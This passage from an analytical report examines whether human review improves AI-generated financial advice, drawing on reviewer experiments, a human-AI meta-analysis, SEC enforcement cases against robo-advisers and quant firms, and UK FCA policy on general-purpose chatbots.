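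Changing the AI worked better. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but no less bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) notes that people's existing biases still influenced decisions, so a reviewer can put back some of the bias a developer has removed.

In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on people who can disregard or reverse a system's output, but that power is of little use if they do not notice the problem or think their employer would prefer the biased decision.

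The experiment supports correcting a known bias in the system rather than relying on reviewers to catch it. It does not show that developers would have found the bias themselves, since the researchers already knew what they wanted the fair AI to change. It also concerns discrimination in hiring and lending, not unsuitable advice. Still, the result probably applies to other errors visible only across many cases, such as an AI adviser recommending fewer stocks to women than to otherwise identical men.

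Asking people to review only uncertain cases may not solve this problem. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers what could happen when a lender is warned that a prediction is uncertain. In its most troubling scenario, the model's prediction favors approving an applicant, but the lender uses the warning as a reason to refuse. If lenders do this more often to people from some groups, review will add discrimination that the model alone would not have caused. This is an analysis of possible cases, not an experiment, so it does not show how often lenders behave this way.

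### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Reviewers make two opposite mistakes. One is over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's recommendation when it is wrong, and it reduces the share of errors they correct. The other is algorithm aversion, which means distrusting the AI's recommendations even when they are right, and it increases the share of correct recommendations they replace with wrong ones.

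The number of overrides does not show whether a reviewer is accepting wrong recommendations or rejecting right ones. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and each overrides 100. The first overrides 60 wrong recommendations and 40 right ones, and the second overrides 10 wrong and 90 right. If overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it and overriding a right one always makes it wrong, the first reviewer leaves clients with 20 more right recommendations than they would have had without review, and the second leaves them with 80 fewer. A firm that set a target for overrides, or treated a low number as proof of carelessness, could not tell the two reviewers apart.

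Better AI can encourage over-reliance. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua developed a model in which people make less effort as an AI improves, so a very good AI can lead to worse joint results than a mediocre one. He tested it by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much screened résumés less well. Reduced effort adds to the problem described earlier, that people miss errors they rarely see.

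Aversion to algorithms has several causes. According to Yang and colleagues' review of earlier research, people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's, trust it less on matters that seem subjective, and may see it as a threat to their authority. Financial planners could have all three reactions, since much of their work involves judgment and their professional standing depends on that judgment.

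Several experiments summarized on Lu's research page tried to keep reviewers engaged. In one at a microlender, evaluators who were reminded that they had the main authority over the decision processed information more deeply and felt more responsible, and their decisions were no worse. In another, evaluators were more accurate when asked to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances. Either method would be inexpensive for a firm to try.

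Changing who sees the AI's recommendation may also help. In a purchasing department at a Chinese environmental technology firm, buyers who saw the AI's recommendations put in less effort, and costs rose. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder, partly because they knew someone could compare their choices with the AI's. An advice firm could have a planner write a recommendation first and let a supervisor compare it with the AI's. That would take far longer than reviewing a finished recommendation, so it would best suit high-stakes cases.

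The German bankers and the evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* also made their own decisions before they saw the AI's output. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may think less independently, so an ordinary approval queue could produce worse results than these experiments did.

### The average across many experiments

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). That loss would move a median performance down to about the 41st percentile.

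The losses were in decision-making tasks, and combinations of people and AI did better at creating content. Combinations also tended to outperform people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The medical studies that Campagner and colleagues compiled, described earlier, are consistent with this.

This is discouraging for recommendation review, a decision task at which the AI may well be better than the reviewer. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so reviewers might do worse in the same comparison today.

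A particular firm's results may differ from the average. The Chinese loan evaluators had twice the AI's default rate when they worked alone, yet they improved on the AI's decisions by correcting some of its mistakes. The meta-analysis also combines many tasks and ways of working, and includes experiments in which people had no information beyond what the AI had. It is therefore better evidence about adding a person to an AI with little planning than about a carefully designed review.

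### What reviewers can learn from a conversation

One of the best reasons to involve a person is that they may have information the AI lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this with businesses that let customers pay later and used a machine-generated score to decide how much credit to give. They randomly gave half of the lenders a slider to adjust the score. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that lenders with the slider reduced their credit risk more on average, and that the benefit was greatest with private customers who had no social media accounts, about whom the software presumably knew less.

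Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied what reviewers do with such discretion at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. The company fully automated its decisions in 2021 but brought loan officers back in mid-2023, when a cap on interest rates made it harder to charge risky borrowers more. An AI now assesses each applicant using more than 20,000 variables. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

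For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the actual profit with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers' changes increased profit on average, and most of the gain came from changing the loan size. The difference in profit varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the money borrowed. This study was not an experiment, and the profits under the AI's terms are estimates because borrowers never received those terms. It also leaves out applicants whom the officers rejected, so it can't show how many good borrowers they turned away.

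The officers contributed more when their notes included information that is hard to put into a database, such as the prospects of the business, family support or the explanation for a lawsuit. Each kind of information was associated with an increase in their contribution of about 0.2 to 0.5% of the money borrowed. They contributed less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or when the case came from a remote area where supervision was harder. These conditions reduced their contribution by about 0.6 to 1%. Signs of fatigue or distrust of the AI, such as working at peak hours or asking again for figures it had already processed, were associated with reductions of 0.2 to 1.4%.

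In July 2024, the company began to judge officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants, and conflicts of interest did less harm. But better incentives evidently do not make up for an excessive workload. Fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm than before, perhaps because officers became more anxious about mistakes.

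A short conversation could be even more valuable in personal advice. The 58-year-old may mention the card debt, a sick parent or a plan to move abroad, none of which the questionnaire covers. A reviewer who reads only the client's written answers may learn less than before, because more clients now write with AI. In another experiment listed on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications while the researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model. When 15 to 30% had used one, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers without more defaults. At 60 to 75%, the applications were too similar to be very informative, and evaluators put in less effort and turned down more good borrowers.

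### From loans to personal advice

Lending experiments probably make it look easier to judge a reviewer of personal financial advice than it is, because a lender eventually learns which approved borrowers repaid. An adviser who recommends 45% in stocks may never learn whether 55% would have been better for that client.

Investment returns are much too noisy to show whether a reviewer improves the advice. Suppose a reviewer moves 10% of a client's portfolio from bonds to stocks. If stocks beat bonds by an average of 3 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 18 points, the change adds an average of 0.3 points a year to the portfolio's return, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. It would take about 140 years of returns for the average gain to exceed its margin of error. Adding more clients would hardly help, because they all invest in the same markets. Even a clear gain in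 returns would not show that the extra risk suited the client.

The lack of a clear outcome also affects the reviewers. A loan officer can learn from defaults, and a lender can pay for good decisions, as the German experiment did. A planner who reviews retirement advice gets little reliable feedback, so bad habits can last a whole career, and the firm may judge the planner by files cleared or client satisfaction. The Zhejiang company's results suggest that pressure over volume makes reviewers less useful, and the earlier trials with clients showed that satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of advice.

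Lending results therefore apply best to parts of advice that have a definite answer. Reviewers can check whether a recommendation ignores debt at 24% interest, exceeds a tax limit or leaves a client without cash for a known bill as easily as they can check whether a loan defaulted, and sooner. Lending results are a much weaker guide to choices between two reasonable portfolios, where an override may replace the AI's judgment with the planner's taste and nobody will be able to show which was right.

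An advice firm could test its own reviewers by giving them a mix of files in which experts have planted errors and files that several planners have independently judged sound. It could randomly vary whether reviewers see the AI's reasons and whether they speak to the client, played by a trained actor. The share of planted errors they correct and the share of sound recommendations they make worse would show whether review improves this kind of advice. For at least some reviewers, errors should be as rare as in ordinary work, because people who expect many errors will look harder than they normally do.

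## Failures and practice in deployed advice systems

Unlike researchers who run experiments on reviewers, firms don't know in advance where the errors are. Some of the errors they missed are now public because the SEC penalized the firms. The SEC's findings often contain enough detail to work out which earlier check could have caught the error.

| Firm | Fault | How long it lasted | Harm to clients | Who noticed |
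|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | Code nearly ignored some investment risks | April 2007 to autumn 2009 | About $217 million in losses | An employee |
| Wealthfront | Software lacked promised tax monitoring | October 2012 to May 2016 | Smaller tax deductions in at least 31% of accounts | Not stated |
| Schwab | Portfolios held cash that lowered likely returns | March 2015 to November 2018 | $187 million paid to settle | The firm's own analysts |
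| Betterment | Tax service switched off for some clients and cut back for others | November 2015 to April 2019 | About $4 million in lost tax benefits | For the coding errors, a client and an outside adviser |
| Two Sigma | Known weaknesses let an employee alter models | March 2019 or earlier to August 2023 | $165 million repaid | Employees |

Wealthfront, Schwab and Betterment ran robo-advisers for ordinary savers. AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma managed money with statistical models, mostly for institutions, so their cases are indirect evidence about personal advice. None of the five cases concerns advice from a language model. All the firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

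### Faults nobody looked for

Wealthfront and Betterment offered tax-loss harvesting, which uses falling prices to reduce an American investor's tax bill. Suppose a client paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $9,000. The software sells the fund and buys a similar one, so the client stays invested and can set the $1,000 loss against taxable gains. If the client buys the original fund again within 30 days, the trade counts as a "wash sale" and the client can't use the loss that year.

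Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid any trade that might cause a wash sale. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), nobody had programmed the software to do so. The software could cause a wash sale by buying a fund back while rebalancing a portfolio, and clients could cause one with their own instructions. Nearly a third of accounts had at least one wash sale, but these made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested. At that rate, a client with $10,000 of harvested losses and a 20% tax rate would have paid about $46 more tax that year.

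A tester could have checked Wealthfront's promise with just one invented client, who sells a fund at a loss and needs rebalancing two weeks later. If the software buys the same fund back, the promise is false. Developers could easily miss this fault if their specification left out the promise, but a validator who read what the firm told its clients would have had a better chance of finding it.

Two coding errors at Betterment disabled tax-loss harvesting for about 760 accounts whose owners had turned it on. One error, which began in April 2016, stopped two databases from sharing information about certain accounts. The other affected accounts held by joint trusts. Each lasted more than two and a half years. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), the firm learned of the database error when an outside adviser who used its platform asked about it, and of the trust error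 when a client asked.

Recommendation review would not have caught either error, because the software made no trades for these accounts and so left a reviewer nothing to read. A much simpler check would have worked, which was to compare the clients who had switched the service on with the accounts the software was scanning. But the SEC also found that Betterment kept no accurate record of who had switched it on between March 2016 and October 2017, so the firm would have needed better records first. A planner writing test cases might have caught the trust error before launch by including a joint trust, just as a planner who knows about foreign pensions would include one of those.

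The coding errors cost at least 700 accounts about $1.1 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $1,570 each. A separate decision to scan accounts less often cost about 25,000 clients $1.9 million, or $76 each. A firm that ranked its faults by the number of clients affected would have put the coding errors last, even though the loss per account was much larger.

AXA Rosenberg's error did far more damage. One part of the firm's model estimated the risks of investments, and another part, the optimizer, used those estimates to choose portfolios. In April 2007, two programmers connected a new version of the risk estimates to the optimizer. Some estimates arrived as percentages and others as decimals, so a 5% risk could appear as 5 or 0.05, and the code failed to convert the decimals. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), this effectively disabled the model's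 control of risks that many companies share, such as industry or country risks.

A validator could have raised the estimated risk of one industry and checked whether the optimizer bought less of it. An employee eventually found the error in June 2009 by comparing the risk estimates with those from a planned replacement and investigating the unexpected results. Few others could have traced it, because only the co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, and a small group of trusted colleagues had full access to the code.

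These tests are easier to design once the fault is known. A validator in 2007 could have chosen from thousands of possible tests, and might have spent the available time on others. A firm has reason to check units and compare lists even when it suspects no particular fault, because both checks take little effort and catch many different faults.

### Faults that staff found and managers left alone

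The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's error wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and wait for the next version of the risk model. When the employee asked whether to inform the global chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no.

Clients were already complaining about poor returns and about owning too much of certain industries, which the error partly explained. The board discussed these complaints at several meetings, including one in October 2009 where Rosenberg said he was not aware of significant mistakes in the model. By then the firm had corrected its American portfolios, without telling some members of the committee that authorized the change why it was needed. The chief executive learned of the error in November from an employee who felt compelled to speak. Clients learned of it in April 2010, two weeks after SEC examiners arrived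 at the firm.

The concealment was the more serious misconduct, but the earlier failure to test probably cost clients more. The error ran for about 26 months before anyone found it and another three to five months before the firm fixed it everywhere. If the losses had built up evenly, roughly nine-tenths of the $217 million would have come before the discovery. The losses were probably uneven because the period included the 2008 financial crisis, but much of the crisis also came before the discovery.

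According to PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud*, the firms agreed in the settlement to hire an independent consultant with expertise in quantitative investing, who would review what they told clients and strengthen the role of compliance staff. Such a consultant could understand the model without depending on its creator.

Prompt action could have prevented nearly all the known harm from unauthorized changes to Two Sigma's investment models. Employees recognized weaknesses in some of the models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023, according to the SEC. During that time, one employee changed more than a dozen models without authorization. In a separate complaint against that employee, Jian Wu, the SEC alleges that the changes began in November 2021 (FX News Group, *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two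 Sigma*, 2025). If so, the firm had at least two years and eight months to fix the weaknesses before the changes began.

Two Sigma needed someone with the authority to set a deadline for repairing the faults it knew about, rather than extra people to find more. The SEC also penalized the firm for violating a rule that protects whistleblowers. That protection matters for safety because an employee whose manager ignores a serious fault needs another way to report it.

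### Faults that people introduced

The SEC's complaint alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least fourteen models to increase his own pay. Validation before launch would not have prevented this, because the alleged changes came later. Requiring a second person to approve each change could have stopped them. The firm could also have compared the settings of its live models with the approved settings every day. Similarly, an advice firm can rerun critical tests to detect when a supplier changes a language model.

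Schwab's fault was in the product's design. Its robo-adviser charged no advisory fee but kept some of each portfolio in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out at a higher interest rate than it paid clients, and kept the difference. The firm's internal analyses showed that this allocation would be less profitable for clients under most market conditions, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Schwab nevertheless stated in its disclosures that it set the amount of cash through a disciplined investment method.

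A client with $40,000 in such a portfolio, 10% of it in cash, gives up $160 a year if the cash earns 1% and the investments it replaces would have earned 5%. A recommendation reviewer would be unlikely to object, because holding some cash is often sensible and the client's file would not show that the amount also suited the bank. More testing would only have confirmed what the analysts already knew. The useful check here was at the specification stage, by someone who could reject a design that put the firm's income ahead of the client's.

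In January 2016, Betterment switched from scanning accounts every trading day to every other day because of limits on how much it could trade. It did not analyze what this would cost clients, though its developers could have run both schedules on past prices and compared the losses harvested. The firm continued to advertise daily scanning until 2019.

A formal human check failed to correct those advertisements. In July 2017, Betterment adopted a policy that made its chief compliance officer, or someone the officer chose, responsible for deciding whether a software change required new disclosures. The false statements remained for another 21 months. The SEC partly blames a lack of procedures for communication between compliance staff and engineers. Without that communication, a person can approve a disclosure without knowing that the software no longer matches it. Betterment did not fix this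 gap until 2021.

A reasonable safeguard can also harm clients if they aren't told about it. From September 2017, Betterment clients could combine its portfolio with one from an outside manager, and sometimes both contained the same funds. In these cases, Betterment limited tax-loss harvesting to avoid wash sales, a kind of protection that Wealthfront had promised but not built. But Betterment did not tell clients about the limit until January 2019, and at least 3,200 accounts together lost about $1 million in potential tax benefits. Some of those clients might have chosen a single portfolio if they had known.

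### Why the public record is skewed

These cases show how faults got past a firm's checks, but not how often the checks work, because neither the faults a firm catches nor the checks that catch them leave a public record. If one firm's tests catch 95 of 100 faults and another's catch 50, the public may still see one scandal from each.

The selection of cases also favors misconduct. In the cases against AXA Rosenberg, Wealthfront, Schwab and Betterment, the SEC objected to what the firms told clients or left out. A firm that made the same coding mistake, found it, told its clients and compensated them would be much less likely to appear in the record. Penalty size is also a poor measure of harm. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty over about $4 million in lost tax benefits, while AXA Rosenberg paid a $25 million penalty over $217 million in losses.

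Britain may begin to collect some of the missing evidence. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in October 2026 that major incident reporting should cover near misses as well as significant AI failures, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The reports would be most useful if firms recorded which check caught each fault.

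Suppose firms reported 200 serious faults in a year, of which tests caught 140 before launch, people reviewing the recommendations caught 40, and clients discovered 20. The tests would have caught 70% of the known faults. The reviewers would have caught fewer faults, but they would have caught 67% of the 60 that the tests missed. Both percentages would be too high, because they would leave out faults that nobody found. The reports would also need to include good recommendations that reviewers made worse, which firms are unlikely to classify as incidents.

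### Where firms place people today

Sheldon Mills led an FCA-commissioned review of how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found that firms have begun to use AI for specific tasks, "mostly keeping humans in the loop", but are already testing systems that act more independently.

Mills describes five roles a person can have, from the least independent AI to the most:

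- An operator uses AI as a tool.
- A collaborator plans and acts together with it.
- A person who uses AI as a consultant receives its recommendation and then decides.
- An approver authorizes actions that the AI has prepared.
- An observer monitors the results while the AI acts within agreed limits.

Recommendation review is mostly the approver's job. Mills expects people in firms to move toward the observer's role, and warns that this makes it harder to trace who is accountable. The change need not make advice less safe. Betterment's coding errors did not show in individual recommendations, but an observer who compared lists of accounts could have found them. The observer needs the right records and must know what to compare, so firms would have to design that work as carefully as the software.

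In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of 118 firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. These figures are from before most firms began testing AI agents, and the regulators planned to publish a new survey in the last week of October 2026, according to EconoTimes. A survey like this can't show whether human involvement improves the decisions.

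Morgan Stanley used expert grading before releasing an assistant that answers its human advisers' questions from a large library of internal research. According to OpenAI, which supplies the language model, advisers and prompt engineers graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the team used the grades to improve the prompts. The bank also ran a set of sample questions every day to look for new weaknesses. After release, an adviser still checks the assistant's output and decides what to tell the client.

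OpenAI reports that 98% of the bank's adviser teams use the assistant, which suggests that advisers find it useful. Showing that the advisers' grades made it more accurate would require a comparison with prompts developed without those grades. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in reporting that its customers succeed.

In October 2026 the FCA published its own examples of AI practice, which include testing a system's results across different customer groups and assigning responsibility for the system. According to EconoTimes, the examples add no new requirements, and the FCA says firms remain responsible for AI services they buy from others. None of these accounts of current practice has a comparison group, so they show where firms place people in the process, but not which placement works best.

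Responsibility within each firm may not be enough if many firms rely on the same model. AXA Rosenberg's faulty code affected more than 600 portfolios because one company used it for all of them. A fault in a popular language model could affect clients of dozens of companies on the same day, and each company might see only a few odd recommendations. *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the review's conclusion that regulators can no longer supervise AI only one firm at a time. Mills recommends that the FCA itself use AI to look for patterns across firms.

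### Chatbots that no financial firm built

Many people now ask a general-purpose chatbot about their finances instead of going to a financial firm. Estimates of how many vary with the survey question and the people surveyed. According to Mills, about 26% of British adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while 9% of consumers use traditional advice. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) covers use rather than trust, citing a Lloyds Banking Group finding that 56% of British adults, about 28 million people, had used AI for financial questions in the previous 12 months. Those questions could range from what an ISA is to which pension to choose.

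AI use is higher among new investors. In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, EconoTimes reports. The survey was small and covered only people already interested in investing, so the figure does not apply to the whole population.

The FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. The same language model could therefore give the same answer under different rules. If a bank offered the 58-year-old an AI adviser, the bank would have to meet the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for customers, and a named senior manager could be accountable for failures. A client who received unsuitable advice could complain to the bank and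 then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a formal route to compensation that people who ask a general chatbot where to invest do not have.

Many people do not seem to understand this difference. In an April 2026 FCA survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% correctly said that someone who received investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool had no formal route to recourse. In the July survey, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated.

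Without a financial firm, most of the checks described so far are also absent, or at least not required. The developer of a general chatbot may hire planners to write tests and training examples, but the FCA's rules don't require it to. No validator has to decide whether the system is suitable for a person with expensive debt. The chatbot might or might not ask the 58-year-old about debt, and nobody at a financial firm has specified that it must.

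The client is then the only person reviewing the recommendation, which is difficult for someone who asked because they didn't know the answer. In Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment, people could hardly tell a better adviser from a worse one. The chatbot also may not correct a client who believes the wrong ISA limit. A client who knows to ask "what should I deal with before I invest?" could get much better advice from the same model, but knowing to ask that takes some of a planner's expertise.

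Faults in a chatbot's advice are also harder to discover afterward. Betterment learned of its coding errors because people who could see their accounts asked why the service was not working. A chatbot's developer usually doesn't hold the client's investments, and may never learn that the client followed the chatbot's advice and kept paying 24% interest on the cards. The client may not realize anything went wrong either.

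The first of Mills's seven recommendations was to secure and adapt the boundary of what the FCA regulates. Another was to develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money. Someone would then be responsible for specifying and testing that service, but its benefits would depend on how well they did this and how many people chose it over the chatbot they already use.

In October 2026, the FCA said it was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Rusu asked the providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their systems produce financial information or advice, but set no deadline. Rusu said the FCA's answer was to make the existing boundary clear, not simply to expand its remit, as Roach reported for Professional Adviser. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said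 the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, questions the FCA's view that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. The distinction can be hard for clients to see, because a person who gives a chatbot their age, savings and retirement date and receives a list of funds has had something very similar to a robo-adviser session.

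A clear disclaimer could correct clients' mistaken belief that they have a right to compensation, and might persuade some people to consult a regulated adviser before a large decision. It would not improve the recommendation. The 58-year-old who reads the warning and continues would get the same answer about the £50,000, with or without any mention of the debt.
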